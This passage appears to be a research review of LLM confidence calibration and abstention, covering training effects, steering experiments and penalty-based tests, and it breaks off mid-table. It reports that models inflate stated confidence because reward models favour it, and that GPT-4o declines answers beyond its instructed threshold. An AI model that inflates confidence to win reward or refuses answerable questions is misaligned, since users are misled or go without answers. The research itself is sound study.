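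*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in three sizes of Qwen3. On a test of common sense, imitation training cut the largest model's ECE from 0.168 to 0.060, while reward training cut it only to 0.148. Reward training improved accuracy more, by 3.3 points versus 0.8. However, the reward-trained models reasoned before answering and the imitation-trained ones answered directly, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

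These models, too, were overconfident from the start. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question before the new training. The answer had a probability above 99% in about 95% to 99.9% of them, depending on the model and the test. Reward training strengthens responses that a model already produces, so it had almost no doubtful responses to strengthen.

Imitation does not always improve calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that, on text-generation tasks, calibration worsened after imitation in 112 of 216 combinations of experimental conditions and improved in the other 104. Scores changed for reasons other than the quality of the output, such as how close the text was to the training examples. The calculation for imitation assumes that the examples resemble the questions the model will face later, which often won't be true.

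Reward training can reverse the relation between a confidence score and correctness without making the score less informative. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained copies of one Qwen model on mathematics and measured confidence by how concentrated the token probabilities were. Before any reasoning, the AUROC for separating problems the model would solve from those it wouldn't was 0.594 for the original and 0.320 for the reward-trained copy, where 0.5 is chance. The reward-trained copy was usually more confident on a problem it went on to fail than on one it went on to solve.

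The reward-trained copy had the most useful confidence scores after it had finished reasoning. The most common final answer among its many sampled solutions to each problem was right 57.4% of the time. Using only the most confident tenth of the solutions raised this to 62.8%, but the same filter reduced the imitation-trained copy's accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4%. These results reflect how well the scores rank problems and solutions, so they do not measure how overconfident either copy was.

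Training on human preferences can affect stated confidence in another way. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores as the reward. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models give higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, regardless of the answers' quality. It tested this by attaching high or low confidence scores at random to both preferred and rejected answers, so the confidence scores carried no information about quality. A model trained with a biased reward model can get a higher reward by reporting higher confidence, even if its answers do not improve. The argument about exam-style grading lacks this incentive.

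### Confidence in the model's own answers

People usually ask a model how confident it is just after it has answered. To see whether this affects the confidence it reports, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question and an answer, placing the answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer was the same in both cases, so the experiment tests the effect of who appears to have given it.

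They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of "True", a stated percentage, and a phrase chosen from a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how much higher confidence was, in percentage points, when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The first four rows are averages for the six open models.

| Test | Probability of "True" | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
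| MMLU, multiple choice | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, open answers | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2 on MMLU, multiple choice | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The paper's claim of "up to 26%" more confidence comes from the largest average, 26.8 points. Individual models differed much more. On multiple-choice MMLU, the phrase scores rose by 46 points for Qwen3 30B and only 2.5 for Llama 3.1 70B.

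The paper shows the split between right and wrong answers only in a scatter plot, without separate averages. The model was generally more confident in answers that appeared to be its own, whether they were right or wrong, and the two groups overlapped heavily. The effect was clearest in a cluster of wrong answers, where the model's confidence was almost zero when they came from the user but up to 60% when they appeared to be its own.

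This is the opposite of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which would have raised confidence in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. But in the multiple-choice test, they placed each of the four options in the model's turn, including ones it would never have chosen. The test therefore measures the effect of making an answer look like the model's own. Part of that effect may come from the wording, because the prompt used "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

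The proposed fix, which requires no retraining, is to copy the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. On multiple-choice MMLU, this reduced the ECE by an average of 9.8 points when confidence was measured by the probability of "True", 17.9 when measured by percentages and 26.1 when measured by phrases. It also improved calibration on the other tests, though usually by less.

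Much of the improvement on MMLU may come from lower confidence alone. The models rated all four options separately, and only one in four was right, so their average confidence should have been 25%. Depending on the measure, it was about 50% to 79% when the answers appeared to be the models' own and 34% to 61% when they appeared to be the user's. For percentages and phrases, the ECE fell by almost as much as confidence did, which suggests that subtracting a fixed amount from every score could have worked nearly as well. The repair reduces overconfidence but does not remove it, and the lower ECEs do not show that it makes errors easier to identify.

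### Long reasoning

A model that reasons before answering may settle on a wrong idea early. Each new token depends on the text before it, so the rest of the reasoning may support that idea instead of testing it. The consistency of this reasoning could then make the model more confident, even though the idea is wrong. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, call this hypothesis lock-in. They prove that lock-in makes confidence grow while accuracy stays the same, but the proof assumes that reasoning never changes the initial idea.

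Their experiment gives the theory little support. They gave 47 trick questions to Llama 3.1 8B under four instructions, ranging from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work. When the model answered directly, its accuracy was 46% and its stated confidence was 49 points higher. When it reasoned the most, its accuracy was 74% and the gap was 24.5 points. More reasoning went with less overconfidence overall, although a few errors persisted. On one logic question, the model gave the same wrong answer with 100% confidence both without reasoning and after two or three sentences of it.

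The paper bases its claim of drift on changes in the ECE, but the reported values cannot be right. With the most reasoning, for example, the ECE is given as 0.015, yet it can never be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, which was 0.245. In addition, only 42% of the responses collected contained a usable answer and confidence score, and the researchers note that the missing responses may have been less certain.

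*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested how well models judge experts' confidence in statements about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets consistently made overconfidence worse. Reasoning models were right 48.7% of the time, but access to a search tool raised accuracy to 89.3%. In such tasks, the model may lack facts that more reasoning cannot supply.

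*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports contrary evidence. It compares six reasoning models with similar models that do not reason at length, using six sets of questions. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia, GLM-Z1 was only one point more accurate than its counterpart GLM-4, but its ECE was 0.029 against 0.084, and its AUROC was 0.777 against 0.675.

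The models in those comparisons mostly differ in training as well as in reasoning, so Yoon and colleagues also changed the reasoning itself. Calibration worsened when they removed steps such as considering alternatives and backtracking, and it improved when they gave models without special reasoning training examples of this kind of reasoning. Reasoning seems to help when it questions an answer, but may not if it only elaborates on it. These models are now old, and the results do not rule out harm from much longer reasoning.

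The kind of confidence score matters too. Yaldiz and colleagues took questions that a model had answered with near certainty and replaced its reasoning with reasoning that led to a different answer, taken from another question. The model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. This helps explain why token-probability confidence can be high whatever the quality of the reasoning.

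Confidence can also become more or less informative as a solution progresses. Li and colleagues trained another copy of their model on its own attempts, with a larger model giving feedback on each token. This copy's confidence scores were informative early in a solution, but later they could be higher on wrong solutions than on right ones, which is consistent with lock-in. The reward-trained copy's scores, in contrast, became informative only after it had committed to an approach.

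### Errors learned from the data

A model that perfectly imitates its training data can still be confidently wrong if the data are wrong. Suppose 80% of the training texts that answer a question repeat a misconception. A model that reproduces these frequencies will give the misconception a probability of 80%, and about 13 of 16 sampled answers will repeat it.

Errors caused by missing knowledge are usually easier to detect. Kalai and colleagues show that a model can make such errors even when its training data contain no mistakes, because facts such as birthdays follow no pattern from which it could infer the ones it has barely seen. They prove that a calibrated model that has only been pretrained has an error rate on such facts of at least roughly the share that appear only once in the data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. But a model that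 knows nothing about a birthday should spread its probability over many dates, so its sampled answers will differ. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

The model's errors were more consistent when it was asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts, it answered either 2 or 3 every time, although the right answer is 1. At least half of the answers were therefore the same wrong number, so agreement was at least 50% while accuracy was zero. The errors probably came from the way the model receives text, in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of single letters, rather than from false data. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

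The evidence that false training data cause overconfidence is still indirect. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which models reproduce errors from their data, but they do not measure how confidence changes when the data contain more errors. They also note that later training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

When a model repeats the same error, for whatever reason, safeguards that rely on agreement among its answers can fail. Hiremath and Hiremath propose stopping a model's reasoning when its stated confidence rises too far above the agreement among several sampled answers, for example five. They point out that if all five are the same wrong answer, agreement is 100%, so stated confidence can't exceed it and the rule never stops the model.

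## Do models use their confidence when they decide whether to answer?

Researchers can read a confidence score from a model, but the model itself may not use that information when it decides whether to answer. If it doesn't, better scores would help an outside system filter the model's answers but wouldn't make the model better at deciding when to decline. In the most detailed test of this, by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o was as likely to decline as to answer when its confidence was 77%.

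The design is adapted from experiments on animals. A rat first judges which of two smells dominates a mixture. It then either waits for a reward that depends on having been right, or gives up and starts a new trial. How readily it gives up indicates how unsure it was. For a language model, the first decision is which of four answers to choose, and the second is whether to answer at all.

The study has four phases. Phase 1 measures the model's confidence when it cannot decline to answer, and Phase 2 lets it decline. Phase 3 alters the model's internal activations, and Phase 4 tells the model which confidence threshold to use. The main results come from GPT-4o, and experiments were repeated on Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. Phase 3 used only Gemma, because it requires access to the activations. None of these models is a reasoning model, and all are now old.

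### From confidence to refusals

The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A smaller Gemma model wrote three wrong options for each question: one similar to the right answer, one less similar and one unrelated. For a question about who won a 2010 engineering award, the options were three people's names and "Golden Gate".

In Phase 1, GPT-4o answered 63.7% of 1,000 questions correctly. Its raw token probabilities were overconfident, so the researchers applied temperature scaling, with a constant of 4.1 chosen on a separate 1,000 calibration questions. If two options have logits 4.1 apart, this lowers the probability of the more likely one from 98% to 73%. For DeepSeek, the constant was 29.3. From here on, "token-probability confidence" means the rescaled score. On the test questions, this score had an ECE of 0.037 and an AUROC of 0.746 for GPT-4o. The paper also reports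 an AUROC of 0.90 on the calibration questions.

In Phase 2, the models got the same questions with a fifth option for declining to answer. The accuracies below cover only answered questions and were calculated from the reported shares of right and wrong answers. The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for Gemma and Qwen.

| Model | Accuracy without the option | Declined in Phase 2 | Accuracy on answered questions | Confidence at even odds |
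|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |

The last column comes from a logistic regression that predicts each refusal from the model's Phase 1 confidence and how easy the question is. Easiness here is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o answered the question correctly with the options in a different order.

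P(abstain) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × ease)))

The odds are even when the sum in the inner brackets is zero, which gives the inferred threshold:

threshold = −(b₀ + b₂ × ease) ÷ b₁

For Gemma, b₀ is 2.692, b₁ is −5.575, b₂ is −0.837 and the average ease is 0.66, so the threshold is (2.692 − 0.837 × 0.66) ÷ 5.575, or about 38%. The size of b₁ determines how sharp the threshold is. For GPT-4o, 10 more points of confidence near the threshold lowered the chance of declining by about 12 points.

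GPT-4o's threshold is less certain than the single figure of 77% suggests. The reported coefficients give a threshold of 56% for confidence alone and about 77% for all the predictors together. The higher figure fits the model's behaviour better, because GPT-4o declined more than half the questions and its average confidence, which was within four points of its 64% accuracy, was above 56% but below 77%.

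These refusals didn't separate right answers from wrong ones very well. GPT-4o gave 63% fewer wrong answers in Phase 2 than in Phase 1, but it also gave 53% fewer right answers. A model can use its confidence and still gain little accuracy if that confidence doesn't predict its errors well.

### Other explanations for the refusals

Confidence could predict refusals without influencing them. For example, GPT-4o might decline questions because they look obscure, and also be less confident on those questions. Kumaran and colleagues therefore added three other kinds of predictor to the regression. The first was the difficulty measure described above. The second was retrievability, meaning how closely the question matched the text of Wikipedia articles found by searching for it. The third was wording, represented by ten numbers summarising the question's meaning and form.

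The table compares the predictors for GPT-4o. The pseudo-R² measures how much better a predictor does than assuming every question has the same chance of refusal, from 0 (no better) to 1 (perfect prediction). The standardised effect is the change in the log-odds of refusal when a predictor increases by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

| Predictor | Pseudo-R² on its own | Size of standardised effect |
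|---|---|---|
| Token-probability confidence | 0.106 | 0.99 |
| Difficulty | 0.019 | 0.11 |
| Retrievability | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| Wording (strongest of ten numbers) | 0.017 for all ten | 0.11 |

The paper concludes that the effect of confidence is about ten times as large as any other. That holds for difficulty and retrievability, but the figure for wording does not appear to be standardised. Its standard error is 0.026, and with 1,000 questions the standard error of a standardised effect cannot be below about 0.063. The wording effect is 4.04 times its standard error, so its standardised size must be at least 0.25. Confidence is still the strongest predictor, but its effect is at most about four times that of wording.

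The other measures are also crude. The Wikipedia search failed for 32% of questions, which all received a retrievability of zero. The ten numbers for wording retain only 23% of the variation in the longer representation they came from. Topic or familiarity could therefore have a larger effect than these measures show.

Question properties also mattered more for Gemma. Difficulty, retrievability and wording together gave a pseudo-R² of 0.084 for its refusals, and adding token-probability confidence raised it to 0.143. For GPT-4o, adding confidence raised it from 0.044 to 0.153. Gemma was more likely to decline hard questions than easy ones at the same confidence. For the other three models, difficulty had no clear effect in Phase 2 once the regression included confidence.

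Confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.106 for GPT-4o. By this measure, it explains only about a tenth of the variation in refusals, although pseudo-R² values tend to be low even for useful predictors. Some of the unexplained variation may come from changes in confidence between the two phases. With the new prompt, the model's preferred answer among the four real options changed on 18% of questions, so Phase 1 confidence is an imperfect measure of how confident the model was when it declined. The regression is evidence that confidence plays a substantial role in refusals, but other signals may also affect them.

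The prompt also makes the result harder to interpret. It included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option, along with instructions to be very careful because "it's better to be safe than sorry". A model might therefore have declined because it thought the right answer was missing, rather than because it doubted its preferred answer. These two judgements usually occur together, so the link with confidence is still informative, but the 77% threshold describes GPT-4o under this particular warning. When Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, removed the cautionary wording from a similar prompt, models declined less often but still declined more after wrong answers than after right ones.

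The models were also told to decline unless they saw a clearly correct answer, which amounts to asking them to act on their doubt. Phase 2 shows that they can follow such a request to some extent, but not that they would decline when unsure without being asked.

### Steering the decision from inside

A regression cannot establish that confidence causes abstention, so Phase 3 used activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's internal activations while it processes a question. If the vector represents confidence and confidence controls abstention, adding it should make the model abstain less often, and subtracting it should make the model abstain more often.

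To build the vector, Kumaran and colleagues took questions that Gemma had answered correctly in Phase 2 and calculated a margin for each:

margin = probability of the best real answer − probability of declining

They chose 25 questions with large margins and 25 with small ones, balancing the groups by which option number Gemma had picked. They used only questions Gemma had answered correctly, so the groups did not differ in accuracy. The average probability of the best real answer was 64% in the large-margin group and 29% in the small-margin group. They then subtracted the small-margin group's average activations from the large-margin group's.

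The researchers added or subtracted this vector on 500 other questions. They did this at one layer of the network at a time, with a vector no larger than 6% of the normal size of the activations. Averaged over the layers where steering worked best, the results were:

| | Strongest steering towards low confidence | Strongest steering towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 66.5% | 7.0% |
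| Accuracy on answered questions | 59.2% | 53.7% |

Without steering, Gemma declined about 28% of questions. Steering, a small change to its activations, could make it decline most questions or almost none. Accuracy on the answered questions fell by only 5.5 points as the share it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, so the steering mostly changed Gemma's willingness to answer.

It is unclear whether the vector changed Gemma's confidence or acted directly on the decision to decline. The two groups used to build it also differed in their average probability of declining, which was 12% in the large-margin group and 27% in the other, so the vector may partly represent the decision as well as confidence. Kumaran and colleagues built it from Phase 2 because steering vectors usually work best in the setting they came from, but that choice meant the contrast between the groups also included the decision.

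They tried to separate the two routes with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. One intermediate variable was the shift in confidence:

confidence shift = change in probability of the best real answer − change in probability of declining

The other was a shift in policy, meaning a change in how likely Gemma was to decline at a given confidence in its best answer. Each unit of steering strength increased the confidence shift by 0.107, and each unit of confidence shift changed the log-odds of declining by −5.15. The total effect of a unit of steering was −0.824, so the share passing through confidence was

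(0.107 × −5.15) ÷ −0.824 = 0.67

The policy shift accounted for another 26%. The regression also found a direct effect that neither confidence nor the policy shift explained. The shares don't add up exactly because the model of refusals is not linear. Adjusting for question difficulty raised the share of the effect that came through confidence to 71%.

The 67% is weaker evidence than it seems because the confidence shift includes the probability of declining. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it declined whenever option five, the option to decline, was more probable than every real answer. Any vector that changed a refusal into an answer would have to change the gap between those probabilities, even if it had nothing to do with confidence.

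A change in the probability of declining also changes the probability of the best real answer, which is the other half of the measure. Without steering, Gemma's best real answer had an average probability of 37% and declining had 25%. If a vector acted only on declining and lowered it to 10%, the four real answers would share 90% instead of 75%, and the best one would rise from 37% to about 44%. The analysis would record a confidence shift of about 22 points, even though Gemma's preferences among the four answers had not changed. A better measure would compare only the probabilities of the four real answers.

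Steering therefore shows that Gemma has an internal direction that controls whether it answers, and that this direction differs between questions with large and small margins. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it does not establish that two-thirds of the effect came from changes in confidence.

### Following an instructed threshold

In Phase 4, the researchers gave the models an explicit confidence threshold. They instructed the models to estimate, without writing it down, how likely their answer was to be right, and to answer only if that likelihood was above the threshold. Otherwise, the models were to choose option five, which now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. The researchers repeated the 1,000 questions with 11 thresholds from 0% to 100%.

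A regression predicting GPT-4o's refusals from the instructed threshold alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.105. Adding the model's Phase 1 confidence raised this to 0.241. Confidence and the threshold had similar standardised effects (1.09 and 1.03), while the largest effect among the other predictors was 0.22, for retrievability. GPT-4o's refusals therefore depended on both the instruction and how confident it had been before receiving it.

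However, GPT-4o didn't apply the thresholds literally. A model that did would answer at 80% confidence whenever the instructed threshold was below 80%. At that confidence, GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to decline when the threshold was only about 46%. According to the fitted curve, if told to answer when more than 60% confident, it would decline about 61% of questions on which it had 80% confidence. Even at 100% confidence, it was as likely to answer as to decline when the threshold was about 80%.

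This extra caution may be partly due to the prompt, which made declining attractive by mentioning no penalty for consulting the all-knowing model. GPT-4o may also have judged its confidence on a different scale from the rescaled token probabilities. Still, it declined many questions that it should have answered under the instructions, given how likely it was to be correct.

The other models departed from the instructions in different ways:

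| Model | Instructed threshold at even odds, with 80% confidence | Threshold change offset by 1 point of confidence | Pseudo-R², threshold only | Pseudo-R², confidence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 1.80 points | 0.105 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 0.66 points | 0.342 | 0.368 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 76% | 1.05 points | 0.092 | 0.128 |
| Qwen 80B | 67% | 1.49 points | 0.111 | 0.207 |

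A model that followed the instruction exactly would have 80% in the first column and 1 point in the second. DeepSeek appears closest, but the figures in the first column seem to omit the regression's adjustment for difficulty. Including it could raise DeepSeek's figure to about 96% on an average question, which would mean the model is less cautious than instructed. For Gemma, the threshold in the prompt predicted refusals much better than it did for the other models, and confidence added little to the prediction.

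Gemma's result also required a different prompt. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, it declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and only about a third above that. Kumaran and colleagues tested 20 paraphrases written by another model and chose one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 made it decline more than 80% of questions at that threshold, so the chosen wording was not the only one that worked. They chose it because it produced refusals, not because those refusals were linked to confidence, so the selection does not explain that link. But the result shows only that Gemma could use its confidence to follow a threshold when the wording suited it, and testing the original prompt alone would have shown almost no sign of this.

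Stricter thresholds also improved accuracy only slightly. Each 10-point increase in the instructed threshold raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered by about 1.1 points.

Phase 4 gives another reason to doubt the mediation result. Kumaran and colleagues compared refusals with GPT-4o's confidence before and after it received a threshold. Refusals correlated at −0.69 with Phase 1 confidence and at 0.63 with the threshold. When confidence was measured during Phase 4 instead, the correlations were −0.91 for confidence and 0.11 for the threshold. They conclude that this later score already reflected the decision to decline. The same concern applies to Phase 3, where the steering vector and the confidence shift both came from probabilities measured when the model had the option to decline.

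### What the token probabilities leave out

Kumaran and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence after each Phase 1 answer, using ten phrases from "no chance" to "almost certain". This stated confidence was worse than token-probability confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones in every model, and in Gemma and GPT-4o it was barely better than guessing. It still helped predict which questions the models would decline.

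The last four columns below show the pseudo-R² for refusals in Phase 2. The first is based only on difficulty, retrievability and wording, and the others add one or both confidence scores.

| Model | AUROC: token probability | AUROC: stated | Question measures only | Token probability added | Stated confidence added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.631 | 0.533 | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
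| GPT-4o | 0.746 | 0.546 | 0.044 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.681 | 0.559 | 0.034 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.703 | 0.604 | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

In all four models, each score improved the prediction when the regression already included the other. The same was true in Phase 4, although stated confidence added very little for DeepSeek. Stated confidence still improved the prediction after being rescaled to match accuracy, so the result doesn't depend on the rough numerical values assigned to the ten phrases.

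The models' refusals therefore depended on information that their token probabilities did not contain. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a model separately evaluates its answer, and that this evaluation affects both the confidence it states and its decision to decline. If so, the evaluation affects behaviour even though it is a poor guide to correctness. It may be closer to a tendency to keep an answer than to an estimate of the answer's accuracy. Kumaran later tested this possibility directly.

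The probes of Gemma's activations just before its Phase 1 answers explained 58% of the variation in token-probability confidence and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. The activations might also have contained information about correctness that neither score captured, and Gemma might have used it to decide when to decline. To test this, the researchers trained another probe to predict correctness, removed what the two confidence scores explained, and found that the remainder predicted refusals at about chance level (AUROC 0.51).

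That is weak evidence against hidden knowledge of correctness. The correctness probe had an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below that of token-probability confidence, so it could easily have missed any further information Gemma had about its errors.

A different probe gave a much more positive result. The two confidence scores together predicted Gemma's refusals with an AUROC of 0.72. After the researchers removed what those scores explained, the activations still predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.77. This fell only to 0.75 when they accounted for the probabilities of all four options, and to the same value when they adjusted for difficulty, retrievability and wording. The activations came from Phase 1, before Gemma could decline, so its internal state at that point contained information about whether it would later decline that none of the measured scores captured.

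Kumaran and colleagues do not establish what this signal is. Most of it seems to arise when Gemma reads the options, because activations at the end of the question, before the options, predicted the remaining refusals with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The signal may reflect how well the options fit the question in absolute terms, which the token probabilities discard. The softmax compares the options only with each other, so logits of 3, 1, 0 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of −2, −4, −5 and −5. If all four options fit badly, the best one can still receive a high probability. Information about absolute fit would therefore be useful when a model has been warned that the right answer might be missing. The study did not test this explanation, and a probe's success alone does not show that the model uses the information it finds.

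### How widely the result applies

Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of questions in Phase 2, too few for a regression to show much about what caused the refusals. The finding that confidence predicted abstention in every model therefore applies only to models that abstained often enough under this prompt. Llama might have had a very low confidence threshold for answering, or it might not have used its confidence when deciding whether to decline. In either case, users would see it decline rarely, however unsure it was.

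The study also used only one source of questions, always with four options. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) provides independent evidence from a task in which models could answer a question themselves or delegate it to a teammate. The paper compared these choices with the entropy of the model's answers in an earlier test. Entropy is higher when the model is less certain. The choices were related to entropy even after adjusting for visible signs of difficulty in the question, and in most cases they tracked entropy more closely than the models' stated confidence did. These results support a link between internal uncertainty and the decision to answer under a different set of instructions.

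A model that uses its confidence for one decision may not use it for others. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) examined whether models reason for longer when they are less sure. Accuracy generally rose with the models' stated confidence, but none of the models consistently reasoned for longer when their confidence was low. Anthropic's models often reasoned less when their confidence was high, while several open-weight models reasoned more.

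Following a threshold is also different from choosing a sensible one. Phase 4 gave the models a threshold to apply, but people usually leave models to judge how much certainty a task requires. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that several frontier models did not adapt their abstention strategically when the penalty for errors changed.

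## Do models abstain more when a wrong answer costs more?

How sure a model should be before it answers depends on the cost of an error. The grading scheme proposed by Kalai and colleagues starts from a confidence threshold and sets the penalty to match, but the calculation also works in reverse. If a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses λ and declining scores 0, a model with a chance c of being right has an expected score of c − (1 − c) × λ for answering. It should therefore answer only when

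c ≥ λ ÷ (1 + λ)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 99% |

A model that follows this rule will decline more questions as the penalty rises, unless it is nearly certain of all its answers. The rule assumes that c is the true chance of being right. *BAS* (2026) proposes a way to score models on such decisions and proves that a user who applies the rule does best when the model reports that chance truthfully.

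### Rising penalties, steady behaviour

Wang and colleagues built a test called RiskEval around this rule. They gave ten models questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The prompt listed the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, with penalties from 0.1 to 100. Each model answered or abstained, and stated its confidence. The prompt did not give the threshold, so the model had to work it out from the penalty.

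Wang and colleagues then compared each choice with the rule, using the model's own stated confidence as c. Policy consistency is the share of choices that match the rule. Regret measures how much a choice that breaks it should cost, in the model's own estimation. If the model answers when its confidence is below the threshold, the expected loss is

λ − c × (1 + λ) = (1 + λ) × (threshold − c)

Dividing the regret by 1 + λ gives the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold when a choice breaks the rule. This normalised regret is zero for any choice that follows the rule.

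Raising the penalty hardly changed how often the models abstained. Their stated confidence also stayed about the same, which is correct because a penalty doesn't alter the chance that an answer is right, but it should have changed their decisions about when to abstain. Policy consistency was high for penalties up to 5, but at higher penalties it dropped sharply on the two harder tests. The high values don't show that the models were following the rule, since a model that answers everything will agree with the rule whenever the threshold is low.

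Wang and colleagues also instructed the model to use its confidence when deciding, and to abstain if it was not confident enough. Abstention, regret and consistency barely changed. However, the prompts with and without this addition both included the instruction "provide your best answer", which may have encouraged the model to answer regardless of the penalty.

### Applying the rule from outside

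To see what an outside system could gain by withholding answers whose stated confidence is too low, Wang and colleagues calculated each model's average score with its own choices and with the rule's choices, and divided both by 1 + λ so that large penalties would not dominate. For a model that answers a share q of the questions, this normalised utility works out as

normalised utility = q × (accuracy on answered questions − threshold)

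The table gives results for six of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalised regret | Utility, own choices | Utility, rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 76% | 12% | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
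| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | 0.059 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | 0.117 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 94% | 49% | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

GPT-5-nano is the clearest case, with an average stated confidence of 51% when the rule required at least 91% to answer. At a penalty of 10, answering with 51% confidence has an expected score of 0.51 − 0.49 × 10, or about −4.4 points. GPT-5-nano would have declined almost every question if it had followed the rule, which explains why its utility rises nearly to zero when the rule is applied to its stated confidence. Since declining was nearly always the consistent choice, its policy consistency of 19% suggests that it declined only about a fifth of the questions.

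The improvement shows that GPT-5-nano answered far too often, but not that its stated confidence could be used to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Declining every question would have scored 0, and all ten models scored below that on this test at high penalties, even with the rule. On GPQA Diamond, the rule raised three models' scores above 0 at high penalties, but the highest was only 0.007.

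Overconfidence limits how much the rule can help. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest policy consistency of the ten models because its stated confidence was often high enough to justify answering. But many of those answers were wrong, so it had the lowest utility once the rule was applied. Regret measures whether a model's choices match its stated confidence, so a model that is confidently wrong can still have low regret. Qwen3-Next Thinking had the lowest regret, yet its own choices scored −0.790.

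The rule can hurt underconfident models. On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 81%, well below its accuracy. Applying the rule discarded many right answers and lowered the model's average utility across all penalties from 0.434 to 0.425. The rule helped the other nine models slightly.

### Other models and other prompts

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports a similar test on 11 models, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 for wrong answers and a version with no penalty. The prompts offered "I don't know" as a reply and told the models to maximise their expected reward. On 1,273 medical questions, no model ever abstained, whatever the penalty. Their error rates ranged from about 6% to 36%. With a penalty of 100, a model that is wrong 6% of the time and never abstains loses about 5 points per question on average.

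Penalties did increase abstention on the harder GPQA questions. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% without a penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-Chat's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. These increases are in the right direction but far too small, since with a penalty of 100 a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. Even when a model's reasoning mentions the penalty, its final answer may not reflect it. On one ambiguous arithmetic problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the safest reply was "I don't know", then added "But if forced to choose" and gave a wrong answer.

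Training with a penalty in the prompt didn't fully solve the problem either. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on math problems with penalties that varied from 0 to 10. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points. Among separate copies, each trained with a single fixed penalty, the rate varied by 34 points. The small model could learn to abstain often or rarely, but it had trouble adjusting its abstention rate to the penalty in the prompt.

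Larger models have responded more when the prompt states the confidence threshold. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The prompt offered partial credit for abstaining, such as 75%, instead of a penalty for wrong answers, and told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below that figure. A credit of 75% encourages the same decisions as a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose.

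The next table shows their average scores when a wrong answer cost 1 point, both without and with the scoring rule in the prompt.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
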